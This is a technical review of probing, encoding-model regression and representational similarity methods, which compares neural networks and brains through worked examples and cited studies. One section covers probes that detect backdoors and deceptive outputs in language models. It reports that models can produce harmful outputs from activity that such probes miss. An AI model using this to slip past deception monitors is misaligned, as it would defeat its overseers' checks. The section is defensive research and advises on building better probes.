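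The result also depended on how the researchers coded the factors. On 3D Shapes, another of these test sets, reverse predictivity for DINOv3 was 0.56 lower than for its untrained copy when they coded cyclic factors as angles, but 0.08 higher when they numbered the values of every factor in order. They conclude that comparing reverse predictivity is meaningful only when the factors and their codings are fully specified, and that the comparison does not measure a network's quality.

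On photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 yes/no attributes, the pretrained networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and the untrained ones 7% to 11%. Across all the data sets, no pretrained transformer exceeded 53% of its ceiling. Within the DINOv3 family, the positions in the drawings could be decoded more accurately from larger models but explained less of the variance in their representations. From the smallest model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger network may represent more things besides position, so a feature's share of the variance can shrink even as the network represents it better.

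Kutluozen and colleagues regard the transfer between styles as the strongest sign of learned structure, because the gap between DINOv3 and its untrained copy stayed about as large after the change of style. Results from other networks support this reading less. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the correlation after a change of style was 0.34 with pretraining and 0.31 without. An untrained ResNet-50 did better than the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.27.

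The researchers do not expect general-purpose networks to be linear world models, since a network that serves many tasks benefits from representing more than any one set of factors. The definition is also a poor test of what a network computes. The networks in the controlled experiments computed parity perfectly, but they would fail the test because parity accounted for only a small share of the variance.

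### Features that a linear probe misses

A probe can also fail when the information is present, for example because the layer arranges the values of a feature along a curve. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists several cases, including days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral.

Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, and an analyst numbers them from 0 to 6 and fits a linear regression. Its R² is only 0.66, even with unlimited clean data, because the numbering jumps from 6 back to 0 and the regression cannot follow that jump. Seven yes/no probes, one for each day, would all be perfect, because a straight line can separate any one point from the other six.

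*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that learns from the data which function of a quantity to predict. It searches for a smooth function of, say, a song's release year, together with the weights that predict that function from the representation. It then searches for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, an encoding regression of the representation on these functions shows the shape of the curve. Modell fitted the probe to Llama 2-7b's representations of about 29,500 songs, films and books. The functions it found roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Some functions of time or place were easier to predict than the dates or coordinates themselves.

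Changing the labels can sometimes make a linear probe much more accurate. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that distinguished black stones from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

A linear probe can also fail when a layer stores many more features than it has units, a case that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Each feature has its own direction, and the representation is the sum of the directions of the features present. With so many features, a probe for one also responds slightly to others. If 20 other features are present and each adds 0.05 to the probe's output, together they add 1, which is as much as the probe's own feature would add if its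 signal were 1.

Garg and colleagues compared how many units linear and nonlinear methods need to recover m features when at most k are present at once. Up to constant factors, a nonlinear method needs k log(m/k) units, while a linear probe needs at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) and at most k² log m. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of units needed for nonlinear decoding but multiplies it by three or four for linear probes. These limits apply when every feature must be recoverable in every possible combination. A probe that only has to be right for most inputs may need fewer units.

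### What a nonlinear probe adds

When a linear probe fails, a natural next step is to try a nonlinear one, such as a small network with one hidden layer. It can detect features that lie along curves or overlap with others, but it can also compute the feature itself. As the first section showed, one hidden layer of rectifier units can compute exclusive-or or parity. With enough training data, such a probe could therefore recover four-bit parity from the raw input bits, so its success on a hidden layer of the network being studied shows only that the layer still carries those bits.

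Researchers disagree about whether to use linear or more complex probes. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, supporters of linear probes argue that they are more likely to rely on what the activity encodes explicitly, while Pimentel and colleagues (2020) are among those who use more complex probes to estimate the total information available. A linear probe is appropriate for testing what the next weighted sum in the network could use, and a nonlinear probe for testing whether the information is still present at all.

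Li and Subramani compared linear probes with nonlinear ones, which had 64 hidden units, in their 25 models. The nonlinear probes were slightly better at identifying base forms in most layers, but on average they were less selective for both base forms and inflection. The researchers conclude that nonlinear probes use some of their extra capacity to memorise. For inflection, though, both kinds of probe were already close to perfect on the real labels, so most of the difference in selectivity must come from the random labels. The lower selectivity is therefore evidence that nonlinear probes memorise more easily, which is a good reason to distrust small gains from them, but not that they identify inflection less accurately. Rare words and rare grammatical forms caused most of the errors, so an average score can hide poor performance on cases the network rarely saw in training.

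Nonlinear probes are particularly misleading after an analyst has removed a variable by linear regression. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) examines how much networks that predict the properties of molecules encode about the arrangement of the atoms, apart from which atoms are present. Steier regressed the representations on the proportion of each element and the number of atoms, and kept the residuals. As a check, he tried to predict the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from these residuals. Ridge regression could not predict it, as it should, with an R² of about −0.003 for all six models checked, but boosted decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, reached 0.68 to 0.95.

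For example, suppose a quantity z takes the values 0, 1 and 3 equally often, and one unit's activity is z². Regressing the activity on z removes only the linear relationship, leaving residuals of 6/7, −9/7 and 3/7. These have no correlation with z, so a linear probe cannot detect z. But a decision tree can recover z exactly, because each value of z has a different residual.

A nonlinear probe that fails can be more informative than one that succeeds, as with the unused exclusive-or feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

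### Exclusive-ors that linear probes can read

*Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks (2024) that linear probes can commonly read the exclusive-or of two features in language models. This is surprising because exclusive-or is a nonlinear function of them, and a model has no evident use for most such combinations.

The algebra makes this less surprising. Let a and b be two yes/no features, each coded as +1 or −1, so that their product ab is −1 exactly when their exclusive-or is 1. Whatever the network does, the average representations for the four combinations can be written as

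c + a·p + b·q + ab·s,

where c, p, q and s are fixed vectors. The vector s is zero only if changing a moves the representation by exactly the same amount whether b is present or absent. In a nonlinear network this would be an unusual coincidence. If s is not zero and is not a combination of p and q, a linear probe can read the exclusive-or, provided that noise does not drown it.

A network can make an exclusive-or readable as a by-product of computing other features. Suppose a layer represents x, y and "both x and y", each as 0 or 1. A probe can then calculate the exclusive-or as x + y − 2·(both). *Compressed Computation* offers this kind of explanation, based on a small model of networks that compute such "both" features. In that model, the exclusive-or was linearly readable but needed larger weights than the basic feature. The sum of the squared published weights is about 5.8 times as large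 for the exclusive-or, so a probe penalised for large weights will tend to favour the basic feature.

This imbalance affects whether probes work on new data. Suppose p has length 3 and s has length 1, as for e and h in the 64-unit example, and p, q and s are at right angles. An analyst trains a probe for a on data where b is always absent. There, a and the exclusive-or always have the same value, so the probe learns the mixture p − s, and its output is 10 when a is present and −10 when it is absent. On new inputs where b is always present, the contribution from s changes sign and the outputs are 8 and −8, so the probe still gets every answer right. If p and s had the same length, the outputs on these new inputs would all be 0, and the probe could not tell whether a was present.

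The larger variance of simple features thus helps probes for those features generalise, but it hinders a probe meant to detect the exclusive-or. Trained on the same data, that probe would be the same mixture, dominated by a. On the new inputs the exclusive-or is the opposite of a, so the probe would get every answer wrong, despite being perfect on held-out data from the original set.

Linear probes cannot read every exclusive-or. In the Othello model, a stone's colour is the exclusive-or (or its opposite) of whether the stone is "mine" and whether black is about to move, and linear probes for colour did poorly.

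### Probes for backdoors and deception

Some of the features that matter most for safety are likely to be rare and complex. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several attempts to detect them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found that simple probes could detect hidden backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger appears in its input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive outputs. But Bailey and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can produce the same harmful output from different patterns of activity that the probes fail to detect.

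A deception probe can succeed even if the model does not represent deception itself. In the simplest case, a model lies when it asserts a statement it represents as false or denies one it represents as true, which makes lying the exclusive-or of two yes/no features. If the training set contains only false statements, every assertion is a lie and every denial is honest. A probe could then score perfectly by detecting assertion alone, but it would misclassify honest assertions of true statements as lies. A penalised probe is likely to detect assertion rather than deception, because assertion is the simpler feature and may well have more variance.

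Training data should therefore include true and false statements, each both asserted and denied, with equal numbers of all four combinations if possible. Balanced data remove the correlation between lying and either simple feature, so a probe has to detect the mismatch itself. The test set should also vary the topics and instructions, since a probe could use these to identify the deceptive examples just as well. If the mismatch has little variance, the analyst should try a range of penalties before concluding that no linear probe can detect it.

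### What each result supports

All the results in this table are from held-out data. Even the best one does not show whether the network uses the feature, because only an intervention can test that.

| Probe result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accurate; far less accurate on an untrained copy and on the raw input | Training made the feature linearly readable in this layer | How much variance the feature explains |
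| Linear probe equally accurate on the raw input or an untrained copy | The layer retains the information | Whether the network learned anything about the feature |
| Linear probe accurate, high reverse predictivity | The feature accounts for much of the layer's activity | Whether the activity merely copies the input |
| Linear probe accurate, low reverse predictivity | The feature is readable but occupies little of the layer | How well the network computes it and how much it matters to the output |
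| High accuracy, low R² | The sign of the prediction is reliable | Whether the penalty shrank the predictions or noise added error |
| Accurate on familiar data, poor under new conditions | The probe relies on something that changed with the conditions | Whether more varied training data would give a better probe |
| Linear probe fails, nonlinear probe succeeds | The layer contains enough information to work out the feature | Whether the network or the probe did the work |
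| Nonlinear probe succeeds after linear removal of a variable | The remaining activity can predict the target | Whether the prediction uses nonlinear traces of the removed variable |
| Linear and nonlinear probes both fail | These probes cannot find the feature with these labels and this amount of data | Whether other labels, a weaker penalty, more data or another layer would reveal it |

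## Predicting one system's activity from another's by regression

An analyst has to name a feature before fitting a probe. Neuroscientists rarely know which features a brain region computes, so many use the activity of a whole artificial network instead. They show the same images or sentences to the network and to a person or animal, then test how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicts each brain response. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019), a review, calls this an encoding model. The network is the model, and the target it predicts can be a brain or another network.

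The score is the fraction of the target's variance that the regression explains, so it depends mostly on the features with the most variance in the target. Researchers still often take a high score as evidence that the two systems represent the inputs in a similar way.

### From recordings to a score

1. Record the target's responses to a set of inputs, presenting at least some of them several times. A response may come from a single neuron or from a voxel, a small block of tissue in a functional MRI (fMRI) scan.
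2. Run the same inputs through the model and record the activity of a layer.
3. On part of the inputs, fit a ridge regression that predicts each neuron or voxel from the model's units.
4. Predict the responses to the remaining inputs, and calculate the explained variance or the correlation between predicted and actual responses.
5. Divide the result by a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given the noise in the recordings.
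6. Average over neurons or voxels.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) follows this procedure for human fMRI and single neurons in macaques. It tests every other layer of each model and chooses one of 21 penalties for each voxel or neuron, because some recording sites are noisier than others.

Researchers usually estimate noise ceilings from responses to repeated inputs. If a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, no model can predict that variation from the picture. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses recordings from two macaques that saw 100 test images about 30 times each. It keeps only the recording channels with a reliability above 0.3. The median ceiling is 0.71 for one animal and 0.83 for the other.

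A score well above zero is not impressive by itself. According to *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, even trivial models explain a small but significant amount of variance in sensory regions.

### How a model can score 90% without one of two computations

Suppose the target is the 64-unit layer, and its noise changes every time an input is repeated. The easy feature e and the hard feature h together account for 55.6% of the variance, so no model can explain more than that. A model that contains both features reaches this ceiling. A model that contains only e explains 50% of the variance, which is 90% of the attainable score, although it lacks one of the target's two computations. A model that contains only h reaches 10% of the attainable score.

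Reporting correlations makes the gap look even smaller. If every unit in the target mixes the features and the noise in the same proportions, the model with only e has a correlation of 0.71 and the model with both has 0.75, so the first gets 95% of the attainable correlation. Rescaling every unit to a variance of 1 would not help in this case, because h would still be a small part of each unit's activity.

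The ranking can reverse if the noise is repeatable, for example because it follows a property of the input that doesn't affect the outputs. The ceiling is then 100%, and a model that contains e and the two strong noise directions explains 72% of the variance, compared with 55.6% for the model that contains e and h.

The strength of h in the model matters much less than its strength in the target, because a regression without a penalty can compensate for a weak predictor by giving it a larger weight, as Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of their overview. But if the model is a copy of the layer, a ridge penalty of 1 (in the previous section's units) cuts h's contribution to the score by a quarter and e's by only 1%.

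### Ceilings that come from other people

Some researchers estimate the ceiling on a model's accuracy by predicting one person's brain activity from another's. They reason that we can't expect a model to predict a brain better than another brain does. Lampinen and colleagues object that two people may compute the same feature even though neither person's activity can predict how the other computes it.

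Exclusive-or (XOR) shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two people use the two codes for XOR described earlier. The first person's units are "at least one" and "not both", and the second person's are "only x" and "only y". All four inputs are equally common and there is no noise. The table shows how well different systems predict the second person's two units.

| Predictor | Computes XOR? | Variance explained |
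|---|---|---|
| The first person's two units | Yes | 33% |
| A model with one unit for XOR | Yes | 33% |
| A model with one unit for each input bit | No | 67% |

The between-subject ceiling is 33%. Using it means counting two-thirds of the second person's activity as noise, even though that activity would be identical on every repetition. The model that copies the input bits scores twice this ceiling, because most of the variance in "only x" and "only y" comes from the difference between x and y, a linear feature. A ceiling measured by repeating the inputs would be 100%, and no model in the table reaches that.

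Lampinen and colleagues cite brain data in which less than half of the repeatable activity is shared across people. In *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025) scanned eight people while they listened to 200 sentences three times each. They computed principal components from seven people's responses and used them to predict the eighth person's voxel responses. Prediction was best with two components, which explained 11.9% of the variance on average. Based on the repetitions, a model could have explained at most 41.2%, so the two components captured 29% of the explainable variance. One component varied with how hard a sentence is to process, and the other with how abstract its meaning is.

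The remaining 71% is repeatable within a person, but this does not show that it consists of shared computations in different codes. Some of it may reflect real differences in how people process sentences. Some may also be shared but too weak to detect. Each extra component adds a weight that the regression has to estimate from about 160 sentences, and a weakly shared component might improve predictions too little to offset the added estimation error. The large gap between the two kinds of ceiling is a good reason to report both.

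### Why very different networks get similar scores

Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, compared 72 networks as predictors of fMRI activity in 16 visual regions. Large differences in architecture had very little effect on the scores, but the training task had a clear effect. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) likewise found minimal differences between architectures in predicting macaque visual cortex. One family of networks stood out in the first visual area, but its designers had built in known properties of that area.

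Lampinen and colleagues suggest that representation bias might help explain a later result of this kind from Conwell's group. If the simplest or most common features dominate every network's representation, whatever its training objective, then networks that differ in their harder features could still predict brain activity about equally well. For the scores to be so similar, the simple or common features must also account for much of the variance in the brain recordings. The result has at least three rival explanations.

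*System identification of neural systems* compares networks trained on ImageNet, so the shared training data may have made them similar.

A regression on thousands of units is flexible enough to find a good prediction in many different representations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. Measures that allow less refitting, including distance-based ones, distinguished both model families and brain regions better than linear regression did. The networks therefore differ in ways that regression hides. Distance-based measures are sensitive to high-variance features, so this result also counts against the idea that the same features dominate all these networks in the same proportions.

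**Effective dimensionality** is the number of directions over which a representation spreads its variance, often calculated as the squared sum of the component variances divided by the sum of their squares. For the 64-unit layer it is 324/90.3, or about 3.6. A layer with a higher effective dimensionality gives the regression more strong signals to combine, so networks with similarly high values might score alike even if their dominant features differ. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) separates the prediction error into the effects of the model's component variances, the components' alignment with the brain responses, and the size of the training set. Several different geometries gave similarly low errors, so similar scores are weak evidence that two networks share a geometry.

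Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) provides evidence relevant to several of these explanations. They took over 200,000 principal components from networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or task. For each component, they measured how well other networks predicted it, which they call its universality, and how well the fMRI responses of eight people to 872 images predicted it. Most components were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. The few universal ones were the easiest to predict from brain activity. Across the three sets of trained networks, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.61 to 0.68.

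Universal components also tended to have high variance. Controlling for a component's rank by variance lowered the correlation to between 0.29 and 0.40. Variance therefore accounts for part of the relationship, as the bias explanation predicts, but not all of it.

In networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components of the penultimate layer grouped images into categories such as people, animals and food, rather than by simple image properties. Untrained networks shared components too, but these mostly followed coarse patterns of light and dark and were much harder to predict from brain activity. If a bias towards the simplest features explains the similar scores, those features can't be the ones closest to the pixels. They could be the easiest to learn among the features that help with the tasks, but Chen and Bonner did not measure how hard each component was to compute.

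In a preliminary comparison, networks trained on distinct sets of images, such as faces, objects and large-scale places, also shared some components, and these were the most similar to the brain. Training on the same images therefore can't fully explain the convergence, although all natural photographs have some properties in common.

Representation bias plausibly contributes, but the evidence does not yet separate its effect from those of the other explanations. The explanations are compatible, since a flexible regression will find shared features more easily if they have high variance.

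### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to score each component of the target separately. In the 64-unit example, a model with only e predicts direction u perfectly and direction v not at all, which shows that h is missing. However, weak components take much more data to measure. If the recording noise is equal in both directions, h needs nine times as many repetitions as e for the same reliability. Principal components may also mix several features or have no effect on behaviour.

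Researchers can divide the model instead of the target. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reduces each of 162 models to 50 dimensions, then repeats the regression using only the more universal or the more specific half of those dimensions. This tests which part of a model makes the predictions, but not what the model fails to predict. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limits the number of model units in the regression. In the second visual area, the candidate models differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units contributed.

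A second remedy is to predict in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts each neuron from the model, then each model unit from the neurons. It repeats the analysis with the 20% of model units that are easiest to predict from the neurons and with the 20% that are hardest. The reverse direction detects activity in the model that has no counterpart in the brain, but not a computation that the model lacks. For example, the 64-unit layer perfectly predicts a model that contains only e. A low reverse score can also result from recording too few neurons. The two macaques mentioned above provided only 157 and 141 usable recording channels, far fewer than the number of units in most networks.

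Choosing inputs on which the candidate features disagree is more informative. If e is present in every test input, it contributes no variance, so h accounts for all of the predictable activity and the model with only e scores zero. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* shows how the choice of images can change a comparison between AlexNet (an early convolutional network) and a vision transformer. On ordinary images, their explained variance differed by at most 10 percentage points, and AlexNet did better in lower-level visual areas. On synthetic images unlike those used to fit the regressions, the transformer did better in both lower and higher areas, by up to 25 points. The larger gap may reflect features that ordinary images hide, or AlexNet's fitted weights may transfer less well.

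This approach requires new recordings and a hypothesis about which features to separate. Holding the strongest feature constant also leaves less signal, so the measurements must be repeated more times. In the example, the predictable share of the variance falls from 55.6% to 11%.

Finally, researchers can report the model's behaviour alongside its score. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* recommends testing whether a model reproduces people's errors and confusions, ideally for individual stimuli. A model without h would perform at chance on any task that requires h. But two systems can behave alike for different reasons, and an experiment can test only a few of the tasks a brain performs.

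| Test in the 64-unit example | Model with only e | Model with e and h |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attainable variance | 90% | 100% |
| Prediction of direction v alone | 0% | 100% |
| Prediction of the model from the target | 100% | 100% |
| Share of attainable variance when e is constant | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy at reporting h | 50% | 100% |

### Whether brains have a similar bias

Brains may also favour simple or common features, but this is a conjecture. Lampinen and colleagues pose it as an open question, and all their experiments are on artificial networks. They cite Gauthaman and colleagues (2025), who found thousands of components in human visual responses, with variances that follow a power law. This finding shows that a few strong components do not describe the whole response, but it does not show that the weak ones represent harder features.

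Researchers could test this directly by training animals to report two features of the same stimuli, one linear and one similar to parity, with equal rewards and equally frequent answers. Once the animals reported both equally accurately, the researchers would measure how much of the variance in neural activity each feature explains. If brains resemble the artificial networks, the linear feature should explain more, and the gap should be smaller in animals that learned the parity-like feature first.

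Such an experiment would have to define difficulty relative to the signals that reach the recorded area, because earlier areas may already have made a complicated property of the image linearly readable. It would also need recordings from single neurons, because an fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons. A feature whose neurons lie close together can produce a stronger fMRI signal than one whose neurons are scattered, even if both cause the same total variance in neural activity.

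## Comparing systems by representational similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by the distances between their activity patterns for different inputs, so it does not need to fit a weight for each unit as regression does. Suppose two networks both represent a robin and a sparrow by similar patterns and a bicycle by a very different one. The networks would be similar under RSA even if they had different numbers of units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes much the same comparison using inner products.

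Researchers can use RSA and CKA to compare a network with a brain, or two networks with different architectures. But unlike a regression, neither method can compensate for a feature's low variance by giving it a large weight, so a feature that varies little in either system has little effect on the score.

### From activity to a score

RSA takes four steps:

1. Show the same inputs to both systems and record the activity of one layer or brain region in each.
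2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs. This gives a square table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Keep only the entries above the diagonal, since the lower half repeats them. A set of 1,000 inputs gives 499,500 distances.
4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The analyst has to choose a distance and a type of correlation. Hermann and Lampinen used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns of activity, and then compared the lists of distances with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Euclidean and cosine distance are also common, as is rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

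Linear CKA starts from two tables of centred activity, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not change if the analyst rotates either representation or rescales it as a whole, but it does change if only one direction is rescaled. The entries of XᵀX are proportional to variances and covariances, and the norm squares them. A direction with nine times the variance of another therefore contributes 81 times as much to ‖XᵀX‖².

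Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Williams (2024) that RSA and linear CKA are equivalent when the analyst centres the data appropriately.

### What the scores do to a weak feature

In the 64-unit example, two inputs that differ in the easy feature e lie 6 units apart along u, which adds 36 to their squared distance. A difference in the hard feature h adds only 4. A random pair of inputs differs in each feature half of the time, and the two features are independent. Leaving out the noise, suppose e and h have variances a and b in one network and a′ and b′ in another. The correlation between the two networks' squared distances is then

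(aa′ + bb′) ÷ √((a² + b²)(a′² + b′²)).

Linear CKA gives exactly the same number. The variances in the example are 9 and 1. Compare this network with one that has only e, one that has only h, and one that computes both features but with variances of 1 and 9:

| How the analyst compares distances | Easy-only network | Hard-only network | Both features, emphasis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, or linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
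| Ordinary distances | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Ranks of distances | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

If we compare networks using squared distances, one that cannot compute the feature h at all looks almost identical to the original, while one that computes both features perfectly looks very different.

Cosine distance does not help, because it corrects for the overall length of a representation but not for the balance of features within it. In the two-feature network, all inputs have representations of the same length, so the cosine distance between any two is their squared distance divided by 20.

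Ranks help more, because they preserve the fact that a difference in e increases distance more than a difference in h, but not by how much. Most of this benefit disappears when the noise is added back. If the noise is normally distributed, its contribution to a squared distance has a standard deviation of about 8. A difference in h adds about half that, so the noise scrambles much of the order that h would produce. A difference in e adds 36, which is still easy to distinguish from the noise.

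### Networks that look alike and networks that do not

Hermann and Lampinen found this pattern in trained networks in 2020. They used the 32-bit strings described earlier, which contain a linear feature and an exclusive-or feature. With five networks per condition, they compared the last hidden layers of networks trained to output both features with those of networks trained to predict a single label. The two-output networks closely resembled networks whose label the linear feature predicted perfectly, but were much less similar to networks that had to rely on the exclusive-or feature. Untrained networks were also more similar to the networks with the predictive linear feature than to those that had to rely on exclusive-or.

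Networks that relied on exclusive-or were not very similar even to one another. Part of the reason may be that they memorised exceptions in the training data in different ways, since the exclusive-or feature matched the label only 90% of the time and there were just 256 training examples.

Similarity depended more on the task when the same researchers trained image networks to recognise one property at a time. Pairs of networks trained on shape had an average similarity of 0.62, and pairs trained on texture, the harder task, had 0.41. Networks trained on different tasks were less similar than networks trained on the same task, and architecture mattered much less. But two untrained networks also scored 0.62, so an analyst needs to know what untrained networks score before treating a raw score of 0.62 as evidence of a shared learned computation.

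Lampinen and colleagues later trained networks on many pairs of features, with five random starts per pair, and compared them using RSA with Euclidean distances. Two networks that both computed parities were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only linear features. The researchers report qualitatively similar results with cosine distance. If RSA tracked computation, networks that computed the same pair would have been the most similar, followed by networks with one feature in common.

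In their 2025 overview, they add that the linear features in such comparisons used the same input bits as the hard ones. A possible explanation is therefore that a network computing a hard feature must also carry information about the bits that feature depends on, and this activity may resemble a linear network's more than another parity network's.

The two codes for exclusive-or described earlier show that this can happen even without noise. Suppose one network has units for "at least one" and "not both", another has units for "only x" and "only y", and a third merely copies x and y. Over many random pairs of inputs, the scores are:

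| Comparison | RSA, squared distances | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The two exclusive-or networks | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Either of them and the copying network | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Two hard-feature networks can therefore have low similarity for a different reason than a two-feature network and a hard-only one. In the 64-unit example, both networks represent h along a single direction, and similarity is low because that direction has low variance. In the exclusive-or networks, the activity that accompanies the feature is arranged differently. Raising the variance of a single exclusive-or direction would increase similarity in the 64-unit example, but would leave the rest of the mismatch between the exclusive-or networks.

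### Confounds in the test inputs

Two networks can also score high because their features are correlated in the test inputs. In the 64-unit example, an easy-only network and a hard-only network have an RSA score of 0 because e and h are independent. If e and h had a correlation of r, the score would be r². Features that agree on 95% of inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so the two networks would score 0.81 despite having no feature in common.

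Two systems that represent different features can score as similar even if the features are uncorrelated, as long as inputs far apart in one feature tend to be far apart in the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a "mimic effect". In their example, one system represents only how objects reflect light and another represents only their shape. In both systems, a light bulb and a glossy balloon are close together, and a dog is far from them.

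To test this in image networks, the researchers trained one network normally on photographs in ten categories. They trained others on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. Those networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present but were near chance without it, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects.

The researchers then varied the positions of the pixels. In one version, categories that were far apart in the normal network's representation also had pixels that were far apart in the image. When the test images included the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The scores were much lower when the pixel positions had no relation to the normal network's distances, or the opposite relation. When the test images had no added pixel, the scores were low in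 every version.

The same method worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched these recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images. The match again depended on the placement of the patches.

Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test inputs a "modulation effect". They use two fixed mathematical functions to show that it can arise without any training. One function turns the straight-line distance between two inputs into a similarity, and the other uses the angle between them. In a data set where inputs at different angles also lie far apart, the two functions give highly correlated similarities. In another data set from the same population, distance and angle are unrelated and the correlation is low.

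These experiments show that such confounds are possible but not that they are common, because the researchers placed the pixels to imitate the target. They argue that such confounds should also be expected in ordinary data because categories form hierarchies. Cats are more like dogs than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so networks that rely on different properties can still produce similar distances. In representation bias, the variance imbalance determines which features dominate a score. The choice of inputs adds a second problem because it affects whether different features can produce similar distances.

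### Which networks have a fixed similarity matrix

The examples so far show that two networks can compute the same function but have different distances between their hidden representations of the inputs. Braun and colleagues work out how much these distances can vary without changing the function in a linear network with one hidden layer. The hidden representation of an input x is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. The similarity matrix contains the inner products between the hidden representations of all pairs of inputs.

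For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. In the 64-unit example, Q could shrink u to a third of its length and triple the length of v. The output weights would compensate for this rescaling, but the RSA score between the original and rescaled layers would be 0.22.

The researchers divide the weights that solve a task as well as possible into four overlapping groups:

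| Solution | What the weights minimise, while still solving the task | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing further | Almost free |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the whole input–output map | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the hidden activity plus the output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | Fixed by the training data |

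(Here X has one column per input.) To illustrate "almost free", they chose weights that arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories. For the last two groups, only rotations and reflections remain free, and neither changes any distance. Within either group, RSA scores between networks therefore depend only on the task and the data. But the two groups generally have different similarity matrices, so comparing a network from each gives an imperfect score even if both compute the same function.

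Noise can explain why a network might end up in one group or another. The error caused by input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, so robustness to it does not restrict how that product is split between the layers. The error caused by weight noise also depends on the split, because errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden activity is large, and errors in W₁ do more damage when the output weights are large. The expected extra error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², which minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise. Robustness to noisy weights therefore fixes the similarity matrix, but robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not.

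In a linear network that receives e and h as separate inputs and has an equal output for each, the solution most robust to noisy weights gives both the same variance, so the 9 to 1 ratio in the example would be inefficient. This does not prove that the ratios found for parity are inefficient, since a linear network cannot compute parity.

Braun and colleagues also tested networks with 1,024 rectifier units on handwritten digits. They reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weights. The altered networks generally lost accuracy faster when noise affected their weights, as the linear theory suggests.

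The theory describes which solutions exist rather than which ones training finds, and training may well favour low-norm solutions. The digit networks started from small weights, and their similarity matrix reflected the task before the researchers altered them. An analyst comparing two trained networks therefore need not expect distances as arbitrary as those in the altered networks, but equal accuracy alone is no reason to expect the same distances in both.

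### Whether hard tasks force networks to agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that a harder task has fewer good solutions, so networks that solve it will resemble one another. They conclude that similarity between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable, and that the choice of similarity measure matters little on hard enough tasks. This seems to contradict the finding that networks are less alike when they compute harder features.

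They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling in the case of rectifiers. A unit is "used" if the next layer depends on it and the task's inputs fall on both sides of the point where it switches on. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a layer can solve the task to a given accuracy, and d the layer's total number of units. If two networks solve the task and are weakly aligned in two successive layers, then at least a fraction m/d of the units in the earlier layer match.

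A rectifier's response bends at the point where it switches on. A linear map cannot create or remove a bend, so the next layers can match only if the bends match too. A second theorem shows that, if the networks have no redundant units, weak alignment at the last layer is enough to imply strong alignment at the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero volume.

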